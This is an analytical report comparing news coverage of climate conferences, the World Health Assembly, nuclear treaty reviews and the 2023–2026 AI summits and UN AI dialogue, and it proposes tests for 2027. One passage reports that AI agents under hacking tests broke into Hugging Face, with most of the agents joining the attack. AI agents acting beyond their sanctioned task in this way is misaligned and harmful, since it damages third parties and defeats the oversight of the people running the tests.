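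It is also hard to tell whether leaders attract the coverage or come because of it. A president's staff will look for events where the cameras will be, so leaders may go to the COP because it is already news. In Antalya, according to the organisers' figures, the busiest day was the second day of the leaders' summit, so an editor who put the conference on the front page that day could have been interested in the leaders, the crowd or both. Past conferences offer a better test, because the number of leaders has varied. If leaders cause the coverage, conferences with many of them should produce a larger rise in coverage than conferences with few, even when climate coverage in the preceding months was the same.

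### Campaigners and protest

The campaigners in a large crowd may matter more than its size. At Belém there were nearly four representatives of non-governmental organisations for every media representative. In Geneva in 1968, by contrast, about forty reporters relied on one American press officer.

*The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres* (Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews that three of them had conducted earlier at four COPs. Journalists and campaigners work side by side there for two weeks, and the interviews showed that they shape many of the messages together, which the researchers call "coproduction". A campaigner can explain a draft, find someone to interview and say why the subject matters to readers at home. Reporters at a treaty conference need the same help, but fewer people can give it. Parsa writes that most campaign groups cannot realistically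 afford two weeks in New York and that their numbers fall as the review conference approaches, when she thinks they matter most.

Campaigners do attend the Assembly. The *Briefing Note on the Seventy-ninth Session of the World Health Assembly (WHA79)* (2026) from PSI, a global federation of public service unions, describes a six-member delegation that included union leaders from Argentina, France, Kenya and Taiwan. But the Assembly covers all of health, and a nurses' union may have come to talk about recruitment or pay rather than the next pandemic.

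Protest is a normal part of the climate conference. UNFCCC's *Observer Handbook for COP 30* (2025) has a section on "advocacy actions" for accredited groups. Bianet reports that climate and rights groups also organised alternative gatherings in Antalya. The *WHA79 Side Event Calendar* (2026) lists a public event called "Walk the Talk" on the day before the 2026 Assembly opened, but the WHO organised it. The calendar would not list demonstrations against the WHO, so it does not show whether any took place that week.

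In its opening week, a COP added nearly five times as much climate coverage in the German newspapers as a climate protest did, so protest alone can't account for the conference's coverage. Protests may still add to a conference's effect by giving photographers something to photograph while officials negotiate.

The last two COPs offer an unusual chance to test whether a bigger crowd brings more coverage. The United States sent no delegation to either, and the official zone in Antalya was nearly twice as busy on its peak day as the one in Belém. If crowd size matters much, worldwide coverage should have risen for Antalya by clearly more than the 23 per cent recorded for Belém between October and November 2025. However, the extra people in Antalya included thousands of the host's guests, who may have had little to tell reporters.

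### Something to report

The Doomsday Clock shows how much attention a single number can bring to an event, but neither the climate conference nor the World Health Assembly has only one. Governments adopted 46 decisions at the climate conference in Antalya. The Assembly's 2026 agenda had nearly 70 items and sub-items, according to Hindustan Times' *World Health Assembly opens on Monday amid global financial constraints*.

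The Assembly also has figures to report. In 2025 China pledged US$500 million, and a separate fundraising event brought in at least US$210 million, according to *Who shows up, who decides* by Geneva Health Files. Its problem is probably that no single figure sums up the meeting. A reporter at a COP can measure almost any proposal against the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which readers may have heard of. Pandemic preparedness has no equivalent. The WHO led its update of 22 May 2026 with *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, which described a decision to ask for a report with options a year later.

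The meetings also end differently. The Antalya talks ran two days late, which kept reporters in suspense over a weekend. Health Policy Watch noted that the Assembly finished "more or less on schedule", and called this rare enough at the UN to celebrate, but it left reporters with less of a story. Suspense alone is not enough to draw public attention, since the 2026 treaty conference also kept everyone waiting on its last day and still drew little.

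### Home politics

At a climate conference, nearly every government has to defend its own emissions promises, so reporters from almost any country can write about their own government. Most parties to the NPT have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have no plans to do so, which gives their reporters much less to investigate. This would explain why the treaty conference interests newspapers in Japan, where disarmament is a domestic subject, more than those in many other countries.

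There is some evidence that a country's domestic conditions affect its climate coverage more than its exposure to climate damage does. Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues (2017), in *Media Coverage of Climate Change*, compared climate coverage in 113 broadsheet newspapers from 41 countries in 2008. They found more coverage in countries with better regulation and less in countries with worsening unemployment. National income per head made no clear difference. Exposure to climate damage had some influence but was not among the main factors.

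The study covers only one year, so it shows which countries had more coverage but not why. It also compares coverage of climate change in general rather than coverage of meetings. But if exposure to climate damage is a weak guide to climate coverage, the enormous damage a nuclear war or pandemic could do does not guarantee coverage either. There is also reason for caution about German newspapers, because Germany scored highest of the 41 countries on the index the study used to compare climate policies.

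Domestic politics helps to explain why American attention did not spike at COP30, where there was no American delegation to follow. It explains attention to the Assembly less well. Argentina's withdrawal from the WHO was a serious matter at home in 2026, but the Assembly gave reporters very little to describe. It dealt with the withdrawal in a compromise text that took note of Argentina's decision and concluded that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO.

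Barkemeyer and colleagues also draw on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that an issue is likely to reach the top of the media agenda only when a recognised problem, a feasible policy and a favourable political moment come together. The theory complicates all these tests because, if it is right, a feature that has no effect alone might still matter in combination with others. A yearly meeting, for example, might greatly increase coverage of a prominent subject without increasing coverage of an obscure one.

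### Crises and specialists

Crises explain why nuclear and pandemic news surges at certain times, but they can't explain the COP's effect in the German newspapers, which remains after accounting for extreme weather. A crisis also doesn't automatically become part of a meeting. During the second week of the 2025 preparatory meeting, India launched strikes on Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, yet Parsa heard no mention of the strikes in a full day of statements. Neither country belongs to the treaty, so the silence was formally correct, but a journalist writing about nuclear danger that day had little reason to attend.

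A shortage of specialist reporters isn't a convincing explanation either. Health Policy Watch and Geneva Health Files follow the Assembly closely, Devex ran a two-day event in Geneva during the 2026 session, and arms control has its own specialist publications. These outlets can explain a draft treaty, but mainly to people who already read about health or arms control. Climate journalism seems to have moved further into general newsrooms. Some of those newsrooms have cut their climate teams, but climate coverage still rose during COP30.

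### The calendar against issue salience

The history of the climate conferences is the best argument against explaining their coverage by the calendar. COPs have taken place almost every year since 1995, but their effect on coverage in the German newspapers stayed flat for two decades and then nearly tripled, which an unchanging schedule can't explain. Heat waves and G7 summits also began to raise climate coverage in the latest decade, although the timing of the summits hadn't changed and heat waves have no schedule. The most likely cause of these increases is something the events share, probably issue salience, because climate change had become a more prominent subject in news and politics.

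The conferences also changed. The 2015 Paris conference produced a treaty, and later meetings were far larger than most of the early ones. These changes could explain part of the COP's growing effect, but not the growing effect of heat waves.

The salience explanation has its own problem in the middle decade. Climate coverage peaked in 2007 and 2009, yet the average COP between 2002 and 2011 had no more effect than one in the 1990s. Germany hosted three of the early sessions, which may have made the first decade's figure unusually high and hidden a real increase. The later average may also be low because it combines the peak years with several quiet ones. Estimates for individual conferences would help settle this, though each would be much less precise.

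Supporters of regular meetings can reply that the meetings help create the public attention they later benefit from. Each conference obliges governments to prepare positions and gives campaign groups a date to organise around. It also introduces some reporters to the subject, and they may keep writing about it. Agreements then go back to national parliaments, where they start new debates. The COP's clear effect in the 1990s, before climate change was a prominent subject, supports this argument.

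Wozniak and colleagues looked for lasting effects of this kind in eight newspapers from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. They found 41,185 articles on climate change or global warming published between July 2012 and December 2019, but fewer than half remained after they removed duplicates and passing mentions. They then counted the articles in each of 391 weeks and tested whether coverage rose only in the weeks of a COP or whether the Paris conference permanently changed its level. Coverage quickly returned to its earlier pattern after each conference. The results were similar for the Fridays for Future school strikes.

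This is good evidence against a large, lasting jump, but a slow build-up would be much harder to detect. If each COP permanently added 0.02 percentage points to the usual climate share, 25 conferences would add half a point, about a third of the German average of 1.56 per cent. Yet each step would be far smaller than the 0.13-point margin of error on the German estimate of a COP's opening-week effect. That study also controls for the year and the long-term trend, so most of the build-up would appear as part of the trend.

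The World Health Assembly is a bigger problem for the argument that repeated meetings build up public attention, because 79 Assemblies have not built up much for pandemics. Perhaps this is because the Assembly covers so many diseases. In that case, a yearly meeting builds attention only if it focuses on one subject. Climate coverage has also fallen since 2021 even though the conferences continued, so regular meetings do not reliably sustain attention either.

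On balance, the evidence suggests that the salience of climate change explains the difference better than the calendar does, though the calendar largely determines when much of the coverage appears. Worldwide coverage rose by almost the same proportion in the months of the 2024 and 2025 conferences, although it started from a lower level in 2025. This pattern is consistent with conferences multiplying existing interest, but two conferences are too few to establish a rule.

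### How to tell them apart

If salience drives the conference effect, climate coverage from March to August should predict how much coverage the next COP adds. If conferences build salience, a COP that adds a lot of coverage should leave it higher than expected the following spring. Researchers could test both predictions with the newspaper data they already have. They would need to exclude articles about the previous or next conference, because otherwise they would be partly measuring the effect of the conference schedule.

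Host countries provide another test. Their newspapers are unusually exposed to the conference, so a lasting effect on coverage should be easiest to see there. Latin American coverage fell steeply the month after COP30 in Belém, which is a discouraging early sign, although one December is little basis for predicting the next few years. Turkish newspapers could now be compared with those of a country that wanted the conference and did not get it. Australia would be the obvious choice because it competed with Türkiye to host COP31 until the last moment, but it ended up chairing the negotiations, which gave its newspapers their own reason to cover the meeting.

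The conference postponed in 2020 is probably useless as a natural experiment, because the pandemic that delayed it also pushed most other subjects out of the news.

The same pandemic makes the World Health Assembly the most promising test. COVID-19 suddenly made pandemics more salient, for reasons unrelated to the Assembly's schedule, and the meeting stayed in late May. Researchers could count articles on pandemic preparedness in the weeks around each session from 2010 to 2019 and from 2022 onwards. They would have to exclude years with a declared emergency or a treaty vote. Other events that usually fall in late May would affect both periods, so their effects should largely cancel out. If the Assembly increased coverage more after COVID-19 than before, salience would be the better explanation. If it added almost no coverage in either period, the problem would lie with the meeting.

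## AI summits and the UN dialogue on AI governance

Since November 2023, governments have also held two series of scheduled meetings on artificial intelligence. One is a run of leaders' summits with a new host each time, and the other is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. France presented its 2025 summit as AI's equivalent of the climate COP, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. The older cases suggest that the summits will probably get more news coverage than the Dialogue, and researchers can check this in 2027, when both series have a meeting.

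### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body with the expertise to assess such models. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the participants wanted to meet every six months.

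South Korea and Britain billed the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, as a "mini summit". Leaders met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Ten countries and the EU declared that their safety institutes would work together, and AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit.

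About 100 countries took part in the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had widened the agenda and used the occasion to announce $112 billion of investment. RUSI's commentary criticises the programme for not following up on what the companies had promised in Seoul. Britain refused to sign the declaration.

The New Delhi summit opened on 16 February 2026 and lasted six days. It was the first in a developing country and the first that did not require an invitation. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted the summit's non-binding declaration, and describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 90 signatory countries, including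 China and the United States.

Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat, no agenda beyond the next meeting and no way to track promises from one host to the next. The summits have also become less frequent. The first two gaps were under seven and under nine months, the third was a year, and the next will be sixteen months.

### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

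The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to inform it. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN finding that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential process on AI governance. The Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. According to the United Nations (2026), its central warning is that policymakers should base their rules for AI on science, but that those who wait for conclusive findings may miss their chance to intervene. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the findings.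 The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

This is a monitoring report, like those of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, but the panel's co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Journalists therefore have no recommendations to check progress against a year later.

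The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre. Delegates discussed the opportunities AI offers, the divide between countries that have it and those that don't, safety, and human oversight. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a pledge to protect children from unsafe AI systems and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. The American speaker was an adviser from the White House science office.

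The meeting's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary that no government had to adopt. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI is promising if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it. Few governments would object to that, so it was unlikely to make headlines.

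The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, which showed disagreement about priorities. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups, including companies and campaigners, put safety first.

### Six hundred thousand people, or visits

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, give attendance as 100 at Bletchley, more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The 6,000-fold rise in a little over two years seems partly to reflect a difference in what was counted. *Scaling the summit*, in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine *Shaastra*, puts the New Delhi figure at more than 500,000 "footfalls", or visits, so a student who came on three days counts three times. Indian officials had expected 250,000 people, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). If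 they were about right, 600,000 visits would average 2.4 per person. Many visitors also came for the public exhibition, while Bletchley had only invited guests.

The figures for the Dialogue also differ. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), a report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, says that one co-chair spoke on the opening day of more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. The co-chairs' later summary lists over 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. The first figures may have been registrations, which were also well above attendance at the climate conference in Belém.

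| Meeting | Dates | Attendance | What the figure counts | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | 100 | Invited guests | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Below Bletchley | No figure published with the comparison | Agreement by ten countries and the EU to link safety institutes |
| Paris summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 1,000 | Participants | Investment pledges, and a declaration without Britain |
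| New Delhi summit | 16–21 February 2026 | 500,000–600,000 | Probably visits, exhibition included | Declaration by about 90 signatories, and investment pledges |
| UN Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | Over 3,000 | Participants | Co-chairs' summary |

These numbers can't be used to rank the meetings and are an even worse guide to press interest. According to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026), a media advisory from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, one press accreditation covered the Dialogue and two neighbouring UN events, so even a full list of accredited reporters would not show how many came for the Dialogue.

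### Coverage of the meetings

We found no published count of news coverage for any of the four summits or for the Dialogue. The closest evidence is a CSIS remark that Seoul had lower attendance than Bletchley and "a bit lower" news coverage, which CSIS thought natural for a mini summit, but it gives no figures. If CSIS is right, coverage may have dropped because leaders met by video, the format was less novel, the agenda was broader, or some combination of these.

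Large news agencies did cover the opening in Geneva. The Straits Times ran a Reuters report, *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up*, which also explained that the dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty. Khaleej Times ran an AFP report, *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). Vibe-coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code, and Guterres used the word jokingly to make a serious point. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) led with his appeal for coordinated action. Donmez featured the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, who told governments not to wait for a global framework before protecting children.

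Other outlets chose their own angles. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) put the host country's minister in the headline, much as Japanese papers lead on Japan when the subject is disarmament. In *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, for the technology site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) linked the opening to the panel's report. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), from South Africa, reprinted much of the UN's press release word for word.

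These seven articles are a minimum, and they don't show how many newspapers used the agency copy or sent their own reporters. But all seven date from 6 July, and most are built around a speech, as one would expect when a meeting opens with a famous speaker and ends with no text to accept or reject. The Reuters and Xinhua reports leave out the disagreement between governments and everyone else over what should come first, while IT-Online's includes it, thanks to the press release. Newspapers in 1968 also tended to leave out the points on which delegations at the Geneva disarmament talks differed.

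New Delhi was covered differently, and ThePrint's *Global media sums up India's AI summit* (2026), an Indian news site's digest of foreign reporting, lists headlines about a plagiarism row, a shirtless protest, speakers who withdrew at the last moment and visitors fed up with the organisers. The same site's *'Global summit-turned-hype show' to 'unignorable market'* (2026) quotes The Economist, which thought the summits had begun as "an earnest discussion of risks" but had since changed. Digests select lively stories, so a representative sample of the coverage would probably look duller.

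Two groups of commentators who followed the summit remember it mainly for its images. Alanoca and Okolo emphasize the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival AI companies, failing to hold hands. Hickok and colleagues emphasize Prime Minister Narendra Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives, probably at the same moment. Both groups think companies had too much influence in New Delhi, so they had a reason to dwell on that moment, but neither names the declaration as what people will remember.

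### Events between the meetings

The best count of AI coverage centres on a product release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mention AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, over the twelve months centred on OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Attention rose tenfold in the six months after the release, from a level that was already historically high. By comparison, a climate conference raised climate's share of German coverage by about half in its opening week. The two figures use different measures and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but the rise in AI coverage was clearly much larger.

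The data stop about five months before Britain held the Bletchley summit, so they can't show what the summit added. They do show that AI was already prominent before the summit, and that experts, political leaders, danger and risk had become more central to the coverage. This earlier coverage may explain some of the attention the summit received.

The biggest story about AI risk in July 2026 began four days after the Dialogue closed. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. AFP, which had covered the Dialogue's opening in Geneva, also covered that report. One participant at an expert meeting on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues,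 said the breach made the lack of outside insight into AI companies more alarming. Their summary attributes the breach to OpenAI's researchers, whereas OpenAI's own investigation pointed to its agents.

Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to coordinate how fast it moves. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Neither story depended on a scheduled diplomatic meeting. The earlier one involved a victim and a startling number, while Amodei was arguing for restraint in his own industry.

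Such events probably drew far more coverage than the Dialogue, but this is an inference from the kind of story each was, and confirming it would require a count of the articles.

### What the older meetings predict

The features that separate the climate conference from the quieter meetings divide the two AI series quite neatly.

| Feature | Leaders' summit | UN Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Irregular, with lengthening gaps | Yearly, but with only one more session mandated |
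| Leaders | At least 20 heads of state or government in New Delhi | More than 60 ministers |
| Company chiefs | A main attraction in New Delhi | Company representatives among many groups |
| Something to report | Investment totals, and who signed | Speeches |
| Who can block the result | Nobody; a country can only stay out | Nobody; the co-chairs write it |
| Campaigners | Outside the main events on the leaders' day in New Delhi | Took part alongside governments |
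| Press access | Varies with the host | Live video |
| Continuity | No secretariat | Joint secretariat of UN bodies |

The figure for leaders in New Delhi comes from *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). The article also reports that attendees noticed fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy than at earlier summits.

A session of the Dialogue without heads of government should therefore be covered much like the treaty reviews, with news agency reports on the first day and little afterwards. It is even less newsworthy than a review conference because its co-chairs can always write a summary, which leaves no failure to report. When the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach agreement in 2026, news agencies reliably covered it.

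A summit with heads of government and company chiefs has more in common with the Nuclear Security Summits, where governments brought pledges that nobody could veto. It should get press coverage, but the guests also influence what that coverage is about. In New Delhi, the most visible guests had investments to announce. The organisers kept civil society groups out on the day of Modi's speech, according to Hickok and colleagues, so reporters there probably had less of the help that campaigners give at climate conferences.

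The third prediction is that greater issue salience raises both, as it seems to have done in German newspapers' coverage of the climate conferences. If so, coverage of the Dialogue could grow without the Dialogue improving.

AI meetings compete with each other for coverage, while the climate conference has little competition in its own field. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI company chiefs joined the G7 leaders in France, the United States hosted a summit on AI supply chains, the UN held the Dialogue and two related events in Geneva, and China held its World AI Conference in Shanghai. An editor who wants one story a year about AI diplomacy is unlikely to pick the Dialogue first.

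### The case against the analogy

People use AI at work, unlike nuclear weapons or pandemic plans. The UN panel's report estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to Fudan University's summary. The companies that make it are famous, with products to launch and executives who like to speak publicly. AI therefore doesn't need scheduled meetings to bring it back into the news, which is what the nuclear and pandemic meetings are supposed to do for their neglected subjects.

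In a 2018 study of six British news outlets over eight months, nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. If that still holds, AI reporters mostly follow companies, and a UN meeting falls outside their routine. However, the study is old, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that politicians and experts became more prominent in coverage after ChatGPT's release. Reporters who now cover the politics of AI might well go to a UN meeting in Geneva.

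The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether to predict more or less coverage. Constant AI news could help a meeting get attention, because readers already know the companies and the worries. It could also reduce coverage, because an editor with a new model, a lawsuit and a hacking story on the same day already has enough AI articles. A big product launch during the Dialogue could crowd out coverage of AI governance, as G7 summits seem to have crowded out climate coverage in Germany in the 1990s.

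The objection also applies more to the subject than to the meetings. The war over Iran kept nuclear danger in the news in the spring of 2026, yet much of the treaty conference's coverage was about a quarrel between two countries. But the critics are right on the more important point, that the analogy does not show the public will ignore AI risk just because it ignores the Dialogue.

A smaller weakness in the comparison is that the AI dialogue is new. The first review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met five years after the treaty took effect, and most of the evidence about neglect comes from much later conferences. Reuters called the Geneva session the "first-ever" government-level dialogue of its kind. The second session will lack that novelty, so coverage may fall for a reason that has nothing to do with leaders.

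### Tests for 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The General Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, in October 2026. The summit will take place at Palexpo in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping it.

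Researchers should choose newspapers from several countries before May and keep to that list. For each week, Monday to Sunday, they would count all articles, those on AI, those on AI governance, and those that name the meeting. An article would count as AI governance if it combined an AI term with a word such as "regulation", "treaty" or "safeguards". The same agency report should count at most once per newspaper, and press releases like the one IT-Online used should go in a separate column.

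Both meetings open on a Monday, seven weeks apart, so each meeting's week can be compared with the six weeks before and the six weeks after it without including the other meeting's week. If a meeting had no effect and the thirteen weeks were otherwise alike, its week would have a 1 in 13 chance of having the most coverage. Real weeks differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check against chance.

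| Prediction | Condition | Measure | Baseline | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York session adds little coverage | No heads of government and no text to adopt | Share of all articles that deal with AI governance, 3–9 May | Median of the twelve surrounding weeks | A rise of 25% or more that is also the highest of the thirteen weeks |
| The summit gets at least twice the Dialogue's coverage | About 20 or more heads of government, and company chiefs | Share of all articles that name the summit, 21–27 June | Share that name the Dialogue, 3–9 May | A share no higher than the Dialogue's |
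| Deals and personalities dominate the summit's coverage | The same | Main subject of each article that names the summit | New Delhi and Bletchley, coded in the same way | More than half of the articles mainly about risks or rules |
| Higher salience lifts both meetings | AI's share of the news in the three months beforehand is at least a quarter higher than before the previous meeting | Share of all articles that name the meeting | Geneva in July 2026 for the Dialogue, New Delhi for the summit | The meeting's share stays flat or falls |

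The cut-offs are choices guided by earlier measurements. A rise of 25 per cent is about half the climate conference's opening-week effect in Germany. For the Dialogue, a rise below 10 per cent would fit the prediction, and one between 10 and 25 per cent would be inconclusive. The factor of two is roughly the first Nuclear Security Summit's adjusted lead over the treaty conference in the American news index for 2010.

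Bletchley is an important baseline because political leaders and company executives also attended, but its agenda was almost entirely about safety. If most articles about Bletchley dealt with risks or rules and most articles about New Delhi did not, the agenda would explain the difference better than the guest list. The prediction about deals and personalities would then need to be revised for summits with a narrow agenda.

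Other events will make the results harder to interpret. The Dialogue meets back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, and around the same time as a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact. The summit adjoins the ITU's AI for Good event, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Researchers should separately count articles that mention only the neighbouring event. The scientific panel plans its first full report for 2027, and if it comes out in the week of the Dialogue, researchers won't be able to tell from a count of governance articles which of the two made the news. Companies can also time product launches for a summit. Researchers should report coverage in the host country's newspapers separately, using American ones for May and Swiss ones for June.

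The salience test is the weakest of the four. It compares two sessions of the Dialogue, and the second will be less of a novelty, which should reduce coverage, but in a city with a large UN press corps, which should increase it. Counts for all the summits since Bletchley would strengthen the test. Paris and New Delhi are the best pair to compare because both summits met in February.

Part of the work can start now, by comparing AI's share of newspaper coverage in three weeks of 2026. These are the week of the Dialogue, 6 to 12 July; the week of 24 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack; and the week of 14 September, after Amodei's essay appeared. If the objection about constant company news is right, AI's share should be higher in the two later weeks. If the share was highest in the July week, that would be evidence against the objection, although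 the AI for Good summit and the panel's report, then only days old, could also have raised July's coverage.

There may be few sessions left to measure. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one session after Geneva. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate.
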